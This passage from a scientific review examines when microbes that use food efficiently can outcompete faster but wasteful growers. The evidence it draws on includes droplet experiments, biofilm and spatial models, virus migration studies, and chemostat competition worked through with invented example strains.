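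A mathematical model by Rabbers and colleagues also favours releasing some acetate, but it explains the droplet result less convincingly. It ranks strategies by how fast the population multiplies over the whole period until the food runs out, so finishing sooner counts as an advantage. When the microbes in each droplet have time to use up all their food, finishing sooner gives them no advantage. The model fits better where microbes must also beat others to the next source of food.

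Some of van Raay's lines, by contrast, did evolve to release less acetate, possibly because their ancestors had already gone through at least 20,000 generations of selection for fast growth. The lines that van Raay started from the original LTEE ancestor changed little in their metabolism, much like the strain Rabbers and colleagues used. Droplets may therefore reduce waste mainly in bacteria that selection for speed has already made wasteful. The experiments also differed in strain and number of transfers, so other explanations are possible.

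In yeast, the answer can depend on how yield is measured. In an experiment published in 2021, researchers treated baker's yeast with a chemical that causes mutations and grew it in droplets through 21 transfers. The selected strains made more cells, but the biomass measurements varied too much to show a clear change. Bangalore Govindaraju measured seven of these strains again. On average, they made 73% more cells per unit of glucose than their ancestor. Six of the seven also made significantly more biomass, by about 27%, and had cells about 15% smaller. They released 4% less ethanol, which suggests a modest shift towards respiration. Some strains grew about 11% more slowly, and the others showed no significant change in growth rate.

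All seven strains had mutations in *HXK2*, the gene for the main enzyme that starts the breakdown of glucose. Bangalore Govindaraju put these mutations into yeast that had not evolved in droplets to check whether they were responsible.

| Change after adding the *HXK2* mutations | Same strain as the ancestor | A second laboratory strain |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass per glucose | +22% | +93% |
| Cells per glucose | +50% | +148% |
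| Ethanol per glucose | −5% | −24% |
| Cell volume | −19% | −27% |
| Growth rate | No significant change | −18% |

The mutations seem to disable the enzyme almost completely. With less glucose entering the pathway, the yeast can send a larger share of it through respiration, which has limited capacity. Similarly, slower import went with less waste in van Raay's bacteria. One yeast strain nearly doubled its biomass yield but grew more slowly, while the other gained less yield and had no detectable loss of speed. These figures describe yeast growing on glucose in shaken flasks and leave out any biomass the cells later make from the ethanol, which could narrow the difference in final yield.

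The droplet experiments compare as follows.

| Microbe | Number of cells | Cell size | Evidence about use of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L. lactis* (Bachmann and colleagues) | Higher | Smaller | More biomass and more ATP per glucose |
| *E. coli* from the LTEE (van Raay) | Higher in all six lines | Smaller, significantly in three lines | Less acetate in lines from later generations |
| *E. coli*, ordinary laboratory strain (Rabbers and colleagues) | +23% | −11% | 9–13% more biomass, same acetate per glucose |
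| Baker's yeast (Bangalore Govindaraju) | +73% | −15% in most strains | 27% more biomass in most strains, slightly less ethanol |

Cells got smaller in every case, but in the studies that also measured biomass, this did not fully explain the increase in cell number. Rabbers and colleagues suggest that cells might eventually reach a minimum size, after which their number could increase only if they used food more efficiently. They ran 25 extra transfers without seeing this change, though that may have been too few.

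### Slow growers from the human gut

Droplets can also protect slow-growing species from fast ones. When microbiologists put a natural sample into rich medium, a few fast growers usually take most of the food, and the slow species become too rare to find. McCully and colleagues compared this standard method with droplets, using microbes from human stool. Each droplet had an oil shell with water inside and outside, so ordinary cell-sorting machines could handle it.

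The two methods recovered about the same number of species, but not the same ones. *Phascolarctobacterium faecium*, a common gut bacterium that is hard to isolate, rose from 0.8% of the original sample to 17.8% in the droplets. A methane-producing microbe, *Methanobrevibacter smithii*, rose from about 0.4% to 6% and grew well in four of six repeats.

Those increases are probably too large for efficiency alone to explain. In private droplets, a species can increase its share 22-fold only if its founders leave 22 times as many descendants as the average founder. It's hard to see how *P. faecium* could use food that much more efficiently than its neighbours. More likely, many of the other cells were dead or could not grow in the medium, and in a droplet no fast competitor got their food. The experiment is good evidence that private food lets slow growers survive, but it can't show whether those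 slow growers are efficient.

Some founders also shared their food. McCully and colleagues report that 80% of their droplets were empty and that 98% of the filled ones contained a single cell. If cells landed at random, the Poisson formula puts that second figure at 89%. About one filled droplet in nine would then have two or more founders, enough for some fast growers to take food from slow ones.

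### Cooperation that needs a partner

A high-yield cell in its own droplet needs no help from other strains, but some cooperative traits work only when two different strains meet. *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* (Van Tatenhove-Pel, de Groot et al., 2021) tested one such case with three strains of *L. lactis*. The first strain eats part of the milk sugar lactose and releases glucose. The second eats that glucose and cuts milk protein into pieces that the first can use. The third, a cheater, uses both the sugar and the protein pieces but supplies nothing.

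The researchers used an average of 0.15 founders per droplet. When the cheater could not grow without the other two strains, the cooperating strains increased in droplets over three transfers, but the cheater won in a well-mixed culture. The researchers then added a small amount of amino acids so that cells could grow a little on their own. With this addition, the cheater also won in droplets, though it could reach only about a tenth of the density that the strains reached together.

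The cheater won because cooperators seldom shared a droplet with their partner. In one version of the researchers' model, a full droplet holds 750 cells. A cheater alone can make 150, and a cooperator alone only 75, because cooperating reduces its growth. If the three strains are equally common and droplets average 0.15 founders, 86% of founders are alone, and only about 4% of cooperators share a droplet with just their partner. If those partners split a full droplet equally, each makes 375 cells. Even then, a cooperator averages about 90 cells at most, while a cheater averages at least 129.

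Raising the average number of founders per droplet makes the two cooperators more likely to share one. At around ten founders, however, nearly every droplet contains both cooperators, so cheaters benefit wherever they are. In the model, cooperators did best at intermediate numbers of founders, and raising the number to an intermediate level also let them gain ground in the experiment. Strain E doesn't need a partner and does best when every founder is alone.

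## Can efficient growers win when neighbours share only some of their food?

In colonies, biofilms (layers of cells on surfaces) and patches linked by migration, efficient growers can win if enough of the food they leave uneaten goes to their own relatives. Cells in these settings share less food than in a shaken flask, where strain F takes over, but more than in sealed droplets, where strain E does. A cell's nearest neighbours are often its sisters, but some food still drifts from one family of cells to another. Most of the evidence comes from computer models, and many of the experiments use viruses.

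### Two strategies on a grid

*Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* (Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer, 2001) compared two types of cell that live on the same sugar. One type only respires, which produces a lot of ATP per sugar molecule, but slowly. The other also ferments, so it makes ATP faster but wastes more sugar.

In a well-mixed population, the fast type always drives the efficient type to extinction. In the spatial version of the model, food and cells both spread by diffusion. If cells move slowly, their daughters stay nearby and each type forms clusters. Much of the food an efficient cell leaves uneaten then goes to other efficient cells. Faster movement breaks up the clusters and makes the population behave more like a well-mixed one.

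*Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* (Amado, Fernández and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the spatial result: the efficient type wins when food is limited, and the fast type wins when it is abundant. A likely reason is that a poor environment supports fewer cells, so clusters are further apart and each gets more of the nearby food.

In 2003 Pfeiffer and Bonhoeffer used a related model to ask whether competition for food could favour cells that stick together. *The evolution of groups of cooperating bacteria* (Kreft and Bonhoeffer, 2005) describes its rules. Food falls at random on a flat grid and then diffuses. Each square can hold one cell, and a cell can't divide if the four squares around it are full. A mutation keeps daughter cells attached to their mothers, and attached and free cells can both be either fast or efficient.

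Attached cells could evolve under these rules even though cells inside a cluster have no room to divide, while free cells can move into empty squares. Pfeiffer and Bonhoeffer suggest that keeping efficient cells together may have been the first advantage of multicellular life, before cells began to specialize.

The two strategies in that model differ extremely. Respiration makes 32 ATP per glucose molecule and fermentation makes 2, but fermentation can consume sugar up to 100 times as fast. In the equations that Basan and colleagues fitted to *E. coli*, by contrast, switching entirely from respiration to fermentation lowers biomass yield by only 24%. The model therefore shows that clustering can help efficient cells, but not how much it would help a typical bacterium.

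Yeast experiments support the idea that sticking together helps. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* (Koschwanez, Foster and Murray, 2011) studied yeast that release an enzyme to break table sugar into smaller sugars. Clumps of these yeast grew in conditions where single cells could not, and they competed against cheaters that didn't make the enzyme better than single cells did. However, the yeast were sharing the sugars the enzyme produced, and they did not differ in how efficiently they used food.

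### Efficient growers in a biofilm

In *Biofilms promote altruism*, Kreft (2004) simulated a biofilm growing upwards from a surface, with oxygen diffusing down from the liquid above. The two strategies come from *Holophaga foetida*, a bacterium that can double its growth rate but halves its yield when it does. Kreft gave each strategy to a separate strain, so at full speed the fast strain consumes four times as much per gram of cells as the efficient one. The fast strain also grows faster at every oxygen concentration, so it would always win in a chemostat.

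In the biofilm, the cells nearest the top get the most oxygen. A cluster that rises above its neighbours intercepts their supply, which helps it rise further. The fast strain leads early, but the efficient strain builds more biomass from the same oxygen. It can overtake the fast strain later if fast clusters haven't already cut off its supply.

Kreft tried several arrangements of founder cells along a surface 200 micrometres wide.

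| Founder cells | Strain that wins |
|---|---|
| 1 efficient cell among 19 fast cells | Efficient |
| 1 fast cell among 19 efficient cells | Efficient |
| 10 of each, in two separate blocks | Efficient |
| 5 of each, alternating (about 20 micrometres apart) | Efficient |
| 10 of each, alternating (about 10 micrometres apart) | Fast |
| 50 of each, alternating (about 2 micrometres apart) | Efficient, after a slow start |

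Efficient growers lost when they alternated with fast ones at an intermediate spacing. At wider spacings, the efficient growers had time to catch up. At the closest spacing, fast cells dominated at first, but some efficient cells formed clusters that later spread through the biofilm in wedges. Raising the oxygen level or thinning the layer of still liquid above the biofilm gave the fast strain a bigger early lead, so it could win at a wider spacing.

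One efficient cell beat 19 fast ones in the first row, but ten efficient cells lost to ten fast ones in the fifth. The results differ because fast clusters consume so much oxygen that they harm each other more than efficient clusters harm them. Replacing nearly half of the fast founders with efficient ones therefore weakened the competition that each remaining fast cluster faced.

A single efficient cell that appears inside an established biofilm of fast cells can't spread, because the fast cells around it take the food it leaves. But when Kreft replaced whole strips of a biofilm, 5 to 100 micrometres wide, with the other strain, efficient strips could invade a fast biofilm, while fast strips could not invade an efficient one. The efficient strain's advantage tended to increase with strip width.

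These simulations leave out death, upkeep and active movement. They also supply food differently from the 2003 model, in which a square receives the same amount whether or not the cells around it are consuming food. In Kreft's biofilm, oxygen flows towards the cells that consume it fastest. Clustering can favour efficient cells in both models, so the result does not depend on one way of supplying food.

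Kreft predicted that efficient growers should dominate real biofilms, and cited as possible support measurements showing that free-floating *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells grew twice as fast as cells attached to a surface. Slower growth could have other causes, such as a poorer food supply, so showing that attached cells are more efficient would require measuring their yield.

### Why clusters have to break up

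Clustering slows the spread of fast cells but doesn't stop it. Wherever fast and efficient cells live side by side, the fast ones increase their share. Efficient cells can still increase their share overall if the groups where they are common produce many more cells than the other groups.

Suppose two patches each start with 20 founders and 100 units of food. E makes up 19 of the founders in one patch and 1 in the other.

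| | Founders (E, F) | Final cells (E, F) | E's share at the start | E's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly E | 19, 1 | 151, 13 | 95% | 92% |
| Mostly F | 1, 19 | 4, 117 | 5% | 4% |
| Both patches | 20, 20 | 155, 130 | 50% | 54% |

E's share falls in both patches but rises overall, because the patch with more E makes more cells. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The overall gain is temporary if the patches get more food but are not remixed, because F would keep gaining share in both until it dominated them.

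The same problem arises in a patch that starts with only E once a mutation produces an F cell. If one cell in a million is F, F needs about 69 hours of full-speed growth to reach half the population, and E doubles about 80 times in that period. *The trade-off between rate and yield in the design of microbial metabolism* (Frank, 2010) found in mathematical models that such mutants make long-lived colonies less efficient.

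Kreft's solution is for clusters to break up occasionally into single cells that settle elsewhere. Each new cluster then starts from one founder, and those founded by efficient cells stay free of fast ones until one arrives or arises by mutation. Droplet experiments break up groups this way at every transfer. Real biofilms shed single cells as well as clumps, but whether they shed single cells often enough would depend on how quickly fast cells arise and spread. The 2003 model did not let attached cells detach.

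### Prudent and rapacious viruses

In a 2006 experiment, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied the virus T4 and its food, the bacterium *E. coli*. They grew both in a large array of wells, each holding a small separate population, and moved viruses and bacteria between wells. Migrants could go only to nearby wells in one treatment, and anywhere in the array in the other.

Migration lets bacteria recolonize wells that viruses have emptied, and it lets viruses reach other wells before their own runs out of bacteria. Too little migration leaves wells empty, but too much can make the populations in all the wells rise and fall together, so that they might all die out.

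Both rapacious and prudent viruses evolved. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when the two competed for the same bacteria, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had the bacteria to themselves. Prudent viruses came to dominate when migration was local, and rapacious ones evolved when it was unrestricted.

*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of research on parasites, explains why movement would matter. A highly infectious parasite soon uses up the uninfected hosts around it, which the review calls self-shading. If the parasite can spread only locally, its offspring find mostly infected hosts, whereas offspring that can travel far escape the shortage their parents caused.

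In *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010) traced the difference to one gene, *rI*. Mutations in this gene made the virus more harmful and were enough to explain why better competitors produced fewer offspring. The mutants were more common when migration was unrestricted. A simple genetic change could therefore make a virus compete better but produce fewer offspring, much as a single mutation can change how a bacterium handles sugar.

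The comparison with strains E and F is limited because, as Bashey (2007) points out, Kerr's prudent viruses showed restraint by infecting fewer hosts, not by using each host more sparingly. A virus that produced more offspring from each bacterium but took longer to do so would be a closer match to strain E.

A later experiment shows that slower viruses don't always leave more offspring. Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017), in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, used a different virus and host, with 12 wells in each population. Each well started with either one strain or a mixture of a fast-killing and a slow-killing strain. Some populations had 8 hours between transfers and others had 24. The longer interval made bacteria scarcer.

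With 8 hours between transfers and one strain per well, selection favoured viruses that killed more slowly, in about 31 minutes. With 24 hours between transfers, it favoured those that killed in about 28 minutes, whether wells held one strain or a mixture. The fast-killing viruses had the higher growth rate over 24 hours, so they did better even when they had a well to themselves. When food is private, selection favours whichever strain leaves the most descendants by the time of transfer, which need not be the slower one.

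The experiment lasted only about 20 virus generations and began with a million viruses for every bacterium. It also selected among strains that had evolved earlier, and those that killed quickly transmitted poorly. Other kinds of restraint might have won if they had been available.

Local migration also favoured restraint in bacteria, but only when competitors were present. *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* (Nahum, Harding and Kerr, 2011) reports work with three strains of *E. coli*. One strain made a poison, one was sensitive to it and one was resistant. The poison-making strain killed the sensitive one, the sensitive one outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant one outgrew the poison-making one.

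The researchers followed the resistant strain, which could evolve faster growth. It ended up the weakest competitor when migration was local and all three strains were present. It became a stronger competitor when migration was unrestricted, or when it evolved alone with local migration. In simulations, patches of faster-growing resistant cells were more likely to die out because they displaced the poisonous strain faster. With less poison around, the sensitive strain could spread and outgrow them.

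Nahum and colleagues measured competitive ability and not yield, so their result concerns slow growth, whether or not it was efficient.

### When relatives compete with each other

Limited movement keeps relatives together, so they benefit from each other's restraint. But it also makes them compete for the same places and food. In 1992 the mathematician Peter Taylor showed that in a simple model these two effects cancel exactly.

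Strains E and F can show how this happens. Suppose each patch has two founders and 100 units of food.

| Founders | Descendants of each F | Descendants of each E |
|---|---|---|
| Two F | 51 | – |
| One of each | 80 | 33 |
| Two E | – | 76 |

If all the cells enter a common pool from which new founders come, a patch founded by two E cells contributes 152 cells and a patch founded by two F cells only 102. But if each patch can send out at most 100 cells, however many it makes, both kinds of pure patch contribute equally. E then gains nothing from its efficiency, because its extra cells compete with each other for the 100 places. E still loses in mixed patches, where F supplies 71 of the 100 cells.

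Efficient groups therefore need some way to turn extra cells into extra groups. Frank's models show that the balance between rate and yield depends strongly on how colonies survive and reproduce, as well as on how closely related the cells are. Timing could be one reason, because if most colonies die or scatter early, F leaves more descendants even when colonies share no food, as it does in droplets broken too soon.

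Amado and colleagues modelled groups that grow and then split in two. Every group gets an equal share of the food, and the cells within a group divide it in proportion to their appetites. In the main comparison, a fast cell's appetite is ten times an efficient cell's. One fast cell among nine efficient ones therefore takes 10/19, or 53%, of the group's food.

The researchers introduced a single efficient cell into a population of fast ones and recorded how often its descendants took over. In a well-mixed population, the descendants did better than chance only where the efficient cell would also win a direct contest. When the cells were in groups, the descendants could succeed even where the efficient cell would lose that contest. In groups of up to five cells, their chance of taking over could be 60 times that of a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage. Over a range of conditions, the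 advantage disappeared once groups could exceed about 17 cells.

Small groups help efficient cells because splitting a small group is more likely than splitting a large one to produce a group with only efficient cells. Low rates of migration between groups did little harm, but above a certain rate the efficient cells' chance of taking over fell sharply to zero.

Amado and colleagues answer the objection about competition between relatives with three features of their model. Groups can expand, so a new cell need not displace a relative. Parents survive alongside their offspring. Groups that grow faster also split sooner, which relieves crowding and spreads their members. Their answer holds where extra cells can found new groups, but the model also helps efficient cells by preventing food from passing between groups.

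### Racing into open space

A population spreading into empty territory can have plenty of spatial structure and still reward speed. For cells that wander at random into space with abundant food, a standard formula, which R. A. Fisher published in 1937 for the spread of genes, gives the speed of the advancing edge:

speed = 2 × √(μ × D)

Here D measures how quickly the cells wander. The formula does not include yield. If E and F wander equally quickly, E's edge advances 89% as fast as F's. E would keep up if its D were 25% higher than F's.

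On separate plates, E's round colony would cover 80% as much area as F's in the same time. If both used all the food in the area they covered, E would still make 20% more biomass, because its yield is 1.5 times as high. But on a shared plate, F would reach much of the open space first and eat the food there.

Expansion can also help cooperators by separating lineages, so that cooperative cells mostly benefit each other. *Emergence of Spatial Structure in Cell Groups and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nadell, Foster and Xavier, 2010) found this effect in simulations. It helps a high-yield strain only if the strain isn't left behind before the lineages separate.

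Viruses can gain more by travelling further than by infecting quickly. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* describes viruses that evolved on agar plates for 550 generations. One mutation made them attach to bacteria more slowly. The mutants cleared larger areas of bacteria and produced more viruses per unit of area, although each infection took as long as before and released as many viruses. The proposed explanation is that less sticky viruses travel further before they infect a cell, so they gain from dispersal rather than from a higher yield per host.

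Efficient cells often win in Kreft's biofilm, even though it also grows into open space. Fisher's formula assumes plenty of food at the edge, but oxygen has to diffuse through still liquid to reach the cells at the top of the biofilm. When the oxygen supply limits growth, a cluster that builds more biomass from each unit of oxygen can rise further.

### Who eats the food a cell saves

Living next to relatives is not enough for efficient growers to win if their food diffuses away. A glucose molecule in still water typically drifts about 2 millimetres in an hour, much further than the width of a young cluster, though cells in a dense layer may eat it first. *Non-Local Interaction via Diffusible Resource Prevents Coexistence of Cooperators and Cheaters* reports a model in which cooperators and cheaters can coexist, but not when a shared resource diffuses beyond immediate neighbours.

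Biologists often express the condition for costly help to spread as Hamilton's rule, which Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, gives as

r > c / b

Here c is what the helper gives up, b is what others gain, and r is how closely the helper is related to them. More broadly, r can measure assortment, which is how reliably the benefits of helping reach other helpers. For an efficient microbe, b is the food it leaves for others.

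Patches with two founders give a threshold for E and F. Suppose a fraction r of founders always share a patch with another founder of their own strain, the rest get a partner at random, and all descendants enter a common pool.

| Fraction paired with their own strain (r) | Descendants of a rare E | Descendants of a common F | Descendants of a rare F | Descendants of a common E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
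| 0 | 33 | 51 | 80 | 76 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 51 | 72 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 51 | 65 | 76 |
| 1 | 76 | 51 | 51 | 76 |

When E is rare, it can spread only if r is above about 0.42, because only then does enough of the food it saves go to other E cells. Once E is common, it needs an r of only about 0.13 to keep F out, because even a random partner is usually E. Between those two values, whichever strain is already common stays common.

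## Does scarcity alone favour efficiency?

Scarce food doesn't always favour efficient strains, although biologists commonly expect it to, just as they expect plentiful food to favour fast growers. When food arrives steadily but stays very dilute, the strain that can maintain its population at the lowest food concentration wins. A high yield can help with that, but a wasteful strain that is good at capturing food can still win. When food arrives in bursts with long gaps between them, surviving the gaps can matter more than yield.

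### The strain that needs the least food

In a chemostat, a strain's numbers hold steady at the food level where its growth rate equals the outflow rate, D. By Monod's equation, that happens when

μ × R / (K + R) = D

Here μ is the maximum growth rate, R the food concentration, and K the concentration that gives half of μ. Solving for R gives the break-even level, which ecologists write as R*:

R* = K × D / (μ − D)

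Litchman, Edwards and Klausmeier (2015) explain in *Microbial resource utilization traits and trade-offs* that the strain with the lowest R* wins because it eats the food down to a level where its competitors can't replace the cells they lose. *Modeling microbial metabolic trade-offs in a chemostat* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to invasion, where a newcomer spreads if its growth rate exceeds the outflow rate in the conditions the resident strain has created.

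Suppose the outflow rate is 0.2 per hour and K is 1 milligram per litre for both of the invented strains. R* is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 milligrams per litre for F and 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 for E. Once F has eaten the food down to 0.25, E grows at only 0.16 per hour, which is slower than the outflow, so its numbers halve about every 17 hours. If a few F cells enter a vessel that holds only E, they grow at 0.25 per hour and take over. F wins even though it never has enough food to grow at more than a quarter of its maximum rate.

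Yield does not appear in the formula, but it affects the size of the population, which is yield × (food in the inflow − R*). If the inflow contains 10 milligrams of food per litre, F alone would build 9.75 units of biomass per litre and E alone 14.5, but F would still displace E.

E can win if its K is low enough. How low depends on the outflow rate.

| Outflow rate (per hour) | R* of F (K = 1) | R* of E (K = 1) | E wins if its K is below |
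|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 7.00 | 0.33 |

Slower outflow makes food scarcer and lowers the growth rate E needs to persist, but with equal K values F wins at every outflow rate. If E's K were 0.5, E would win below an outflow of 0.6 per hour and F would win above it. Ecologists would then call E a gleaner, because it does better when food is scarce, and F an opportunist, because it does better when food is plentiful, whatever their yields.

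### How yield can lower K

Although yield is missing from the formula, it can affect R* by way of K. When food is very dilute, Monod's equation reduces to

growth rate ≈ (μ/K) × R

The ratio μ/K is a common measure of affinity. In the example it is 1 for F and 0.8 for E, so E grows at 0.8 times F's speed on the same dilute food. Growth rate is yield times uptake, and E makes 1.5 times as much biomass from each unit of food, so it must take up only 53% as much food per gram of biomass. Giving the two strains the same K therefore made E worse than F at taking up dilute food.

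If E caught dilute food as well as F does, its affinity would be 1.5, its K 0.53 and its R* 0.18, and it would win. At an outflow of 0.2 per hour, E wins if it catches at least 71% as much dilute food per gram as F does. The protein-budget formula of Mori and colleagues also put E ahead on scarce food because the example assumed equally good importers.

E's advantage in this case comes from the food it catches and uses itself. Any food it leaves uneaten still goes to its competitors, as in a shared flask.

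Litchman and colleagues also describe a model for nutrients that cells can store, such as phosphorus. Growth then depends on how much of the nutrient a cell already holds, and the break-even level can be written as

R* = Km × u / (Vmax − u)

Vmax is the fastest rate at which a cell can take up the nutrient, Km is the concentration that gives half that rate, and u is the amount each cell must take up per hour to keep pace with its losses. A cell that needs less of the nutrient has a smaller u. If Vmax and Km are both 1, cutting u from 0.2 to 0.13 lowers R* from 0.25 to 0.15. Efficiency therefore helps, but a strain could get the same benefit from better nutrient importers.

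For scarcity to favour thrift, the thrift must also involve the scarce nutrient. Litchman and colleagues mention an *E. coli* strain that evolved for a long time with little phosphorus and became a better competitor for phosphorus but worse at using organic carbon.

### Yeast in chemostats

The same strain may waste sugar when it is plentiful and use it efficiently when it is scarce. For *Enzymic Analysis of the Crabtree Effect in Glucose-Limited Chemostat Cultures* (1989), Postma, Verduyn and colleagues grew one strain of baker's yeast at different outflow rates. Below 0.30 per hour, the yeast respired all of its glucose and released only carbon dioxide. Above that rate, acetate and pyruvate, which are partly used food, appeared in the culture. Pfeiffer and Morley's *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect* (2014) gives typical yields for this species of about 0.5 grams of biomass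 per gram of glucose when growth is slow and less than 0.2 once fermentation starts. Scarcity more than doubled the yield without any selection, so finding efficient cells in a poor environment does not show that an efficient type has displaced a wasteful one.

In *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat*, Wortel, Bosdriesz and colleagues (2016) built a simplified model of yeast in which each cell either only respires or only ferments sugar. The respirers have a lower K, and the fermenters have a higher maximum growth rate. The respirers win at low outflow rates because they need less glucose to keep pace with the outflow, but at high outflow rates they can't grow fast enough to stay in the vessel, and the fermenters win.

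At intermediate rates, fermenters and respirers can coexist. Fermenters spread at first, but they release ethanol, which in the model slows fermentation and not respiration. As ethanol builds up, the fermenters' growth slows until the respirers can match it. This requires plenty of glucose in the inflow, because a population with little glucose stays too small to make enough ethanol to slow the fermenters.

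The model cells were also allowed to evolve, starting from a type that both fermented and respired. Fermenters took over between days 4 and 15, and their low yield reduced total biomass. Later, cells that relied increasingly on respiration spread alongside them. By the end, the original mixed type had disappeared and the two specialist types coexisted in the vessel.

Some of the model's agreement with real yeast is built in. Wortel and colleagues didn't know how much of a cell's resources respiration uses, so they chose a value that made the best strategy switch at 0.265 per hour, near where real yeast starts to ferment. Evolution experiments are a better test. Wortel and colleagues report that yeast in chemostats with low outflow shifted from mixed metabolism to full respiration, and that their yield rose. This is the best evidence that steady scarcity can select for efficiency. But cells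 that evolve in chemostats for a long time often also become able to import more food, so higher yield is only one of their adaptations. And because researchers have mostly used low outflow rates, the experiments provide little evidence about whether fermenters would win at higher ones.

By-products can let strains coexist in real chemostats too. In *Coexistence of S. cerevisiae and E. coli in chemostat*, baker's yeast and *E. coli* competed for glucose and reached a stable mixture. Acetate strongly inhibited *E. coli* at the acidity the researchers tested but had no significant effect on the yeast. The R* rule predicts a single winner only if the strains affect each other solely through the food they compete for.

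### Adapting to plenty and to scarcity

Chemostats favour affinity, while batch cultures, such as those in serial transfer, favour fast growth (Wright 2011). In *Comparative and Experimental Tests for a Tradeoff in Bacterial Fitness*, Velicer (1997) tested whether bacteria that get better at one must get worse at the other. He published the work with Richard Lenski in 1999.

The bacteria could feed on 2,4-D, a common weedkiller. Velicer started with a fast-growing strain and a slow-growing one and let separate lines of each evolve in batch culture or in chemostats. The lines first evolved on succinate, an ordinary food for bacteria. Many then evolved again on 2,4-D, some after switching from one kind of culture to the other. Velicer then competed 36 evolved lines against their ancestors under both conditions.

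Of the 36 lines, 22 had become significantly better competitors in the kind of culture they had last evolved in. Their results in the other kind varied.

| Change in the other kind of culture | Number of lines |
|---|---|
| Significantly worse | 2 |
| Worse, but not significantly | 8 |
| Better, but not significantly | 7 |
| Significantly better | 5 |

A strict trade-off would have made all 22 lines worse. Most of the individual changes are too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment could have missed some real losses. One group of four lines, which had moved from batch culture to chemostats, showed signs of a trade-off when Velicer pooled their results. But five lines improved significantly under both conditions, which rules out a general trade-off.

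Each ancestor's history also seems to have mattered. In the first round, descendants of the fast strain improved significantly in chemostats but not in batch culture, and descendants of the slow strain did the reverse. A likely reason is that each ancestor had more room to improve in the conditions it handled badly.

The LTEE gives a similar result. Velicer cites measurements of twelve *E. coli* lines after 2,000 generations of daily transfers. Both μ and K had risen significantly, but μ/K had not changed significantly. Growth on very dilute food depends on that ratio, so the bacteria had become faster on plentiful glucose without becoming clearly slower on scarce glucose.

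An earlier experiment, by Luckinbill in 1984, shows how easily a researcher can create scarcity that doesn't favour efficiency. To compare r-selection with K-selection, Luckinbill transferred some cultures of *E. coli* before their food ran out and left others without food for a long time. No trade-off appeared. Later work, which Velicer also cites, concluded that selection probably acted mainly on maximum growth rate, even in the cultures that starved. Crowding and hunger at the end of each round had not changed which cells ate most of the food.

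None of these experiments measured yield in the evolved lines, so they test whether fast growth conflicts with affinity, not with efficiency. They do show that fast growers are not always poor competitors for scarce food.

### When food comes in pulses

In 2006 Craig MacLean and Ivana Gudelj grew two strains of baker's yeast in competition. One fermented much of its glucose, even with oxygen present. The other lacked some of the proteins that import glucose, so it took up sugar more slowly and respired it. The fermenting strain had a lower yield.

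MacLean and Gudelj found that the two strains could coexist or one could drive the other out, depending on how food was spread over space and time. One would expect the fermenters to win in a well-mixed culture, as strain F does, but according to *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity*, the two strains coexisted in seasonal environments, where a pulse of sugar is followed by scarcity.

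The proposed reason is that the fermenters take in sugar faster than they can process it, so toxic intermediate products build up inside their cells and limit the energy they get (Innovations Report, *Survival of the selfless*). This should be worst when sugar is most abundant, so the respirers could grow faster early in each season and the fermenters later, as the sugar runs down.

Taking turns in this way can keep both strains going. Suppose a culture multiplies 25-fold while sugar is abundant and another fourfold as it runs down, and that the strains have these invented growth rates:

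| | Fermenter | Respirer |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate while sugar is abundant (per hour) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Growth rate as sugar runs down (per hour) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Growth per season when the fermenter is common | × 100 | × 121 |
| Growth per season when the respirer is common | × 159 | × 100 |

The rare strain gains in both cases. When fermenters are common, the abundant stage lasts 5.4 hours because fermenters grow slowly in it, and the later stage lasts 1.5 hours. The long abundant stage favours rare respirers. When respirers are common, the abundant stage shortens to 4.3 hours and the later stage lengthens to 2.8 hours, which favours rare fermenters. With a steady supply, sugar settles at one level, so the same strain is always ahead and this mechanism can't work.

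MacLean and Gudelj's mathematical model matched their measurements, but it assumed that an intermediate product was toxic, so the match supports that explanation without proving it. Either way, the efficient strain does not survive by getting back the food it saves. The results in the table do not depend on yield, and the respirers would do just as well if they wasted half their sugar but kept the same growth rates.

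Spencer (2007) found that a seasonal food supply could also allow two types of bacteria to coexist. In two of three populations, the period after the food ran out had no effect on competition between them, and in the third it favoured one type. Each type's growth depended on how quickly the other used up the food, so the supply of food seems to have affected competition more than the starvation that followed.

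### Surviving until the next meal

Longer gaps between feedings can change which mutants win. In *Experimental evolution of yeast reveals trade-offs between early and late stationary phase*, Tarkington, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) grew yeast on a mixture of glycerol and ethanol. The cultures reached full density in two days. The researchers transferred them to fresh medium every 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 days, so the cells spent between zero and eight days of each round without food. About 500,000 lineages in each experiment carried DNA barcodes, short sequences that let the researchers track how common each lineage was. They sequenced hundreds of successful clones and found that the winning mutations differed between schedules.

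| Days between transfers | Days without food | Mutations in the Ras/PKA growth pathway | Extra copy of chromosome 11 | Mutations in *SMF2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3% | 47% | 39% |
| 8 | 6 | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 13% | 26% | 13% |

The Ras/PKA pathway is a set of proteins that signal yeast to grow. The winning mutations in this pathway mostly disabled genes that restrain it. They were very successful when food never ran out for long, but earlier work had shown that such mutants do badly during starvation. Extra copies of chromosome 11 may help cells withstand reactive oxygen compounds, which build up while yeast grow. The gene *SMF2* helps control manganese inside the cell, but it is less clear why losing or altering it helped.

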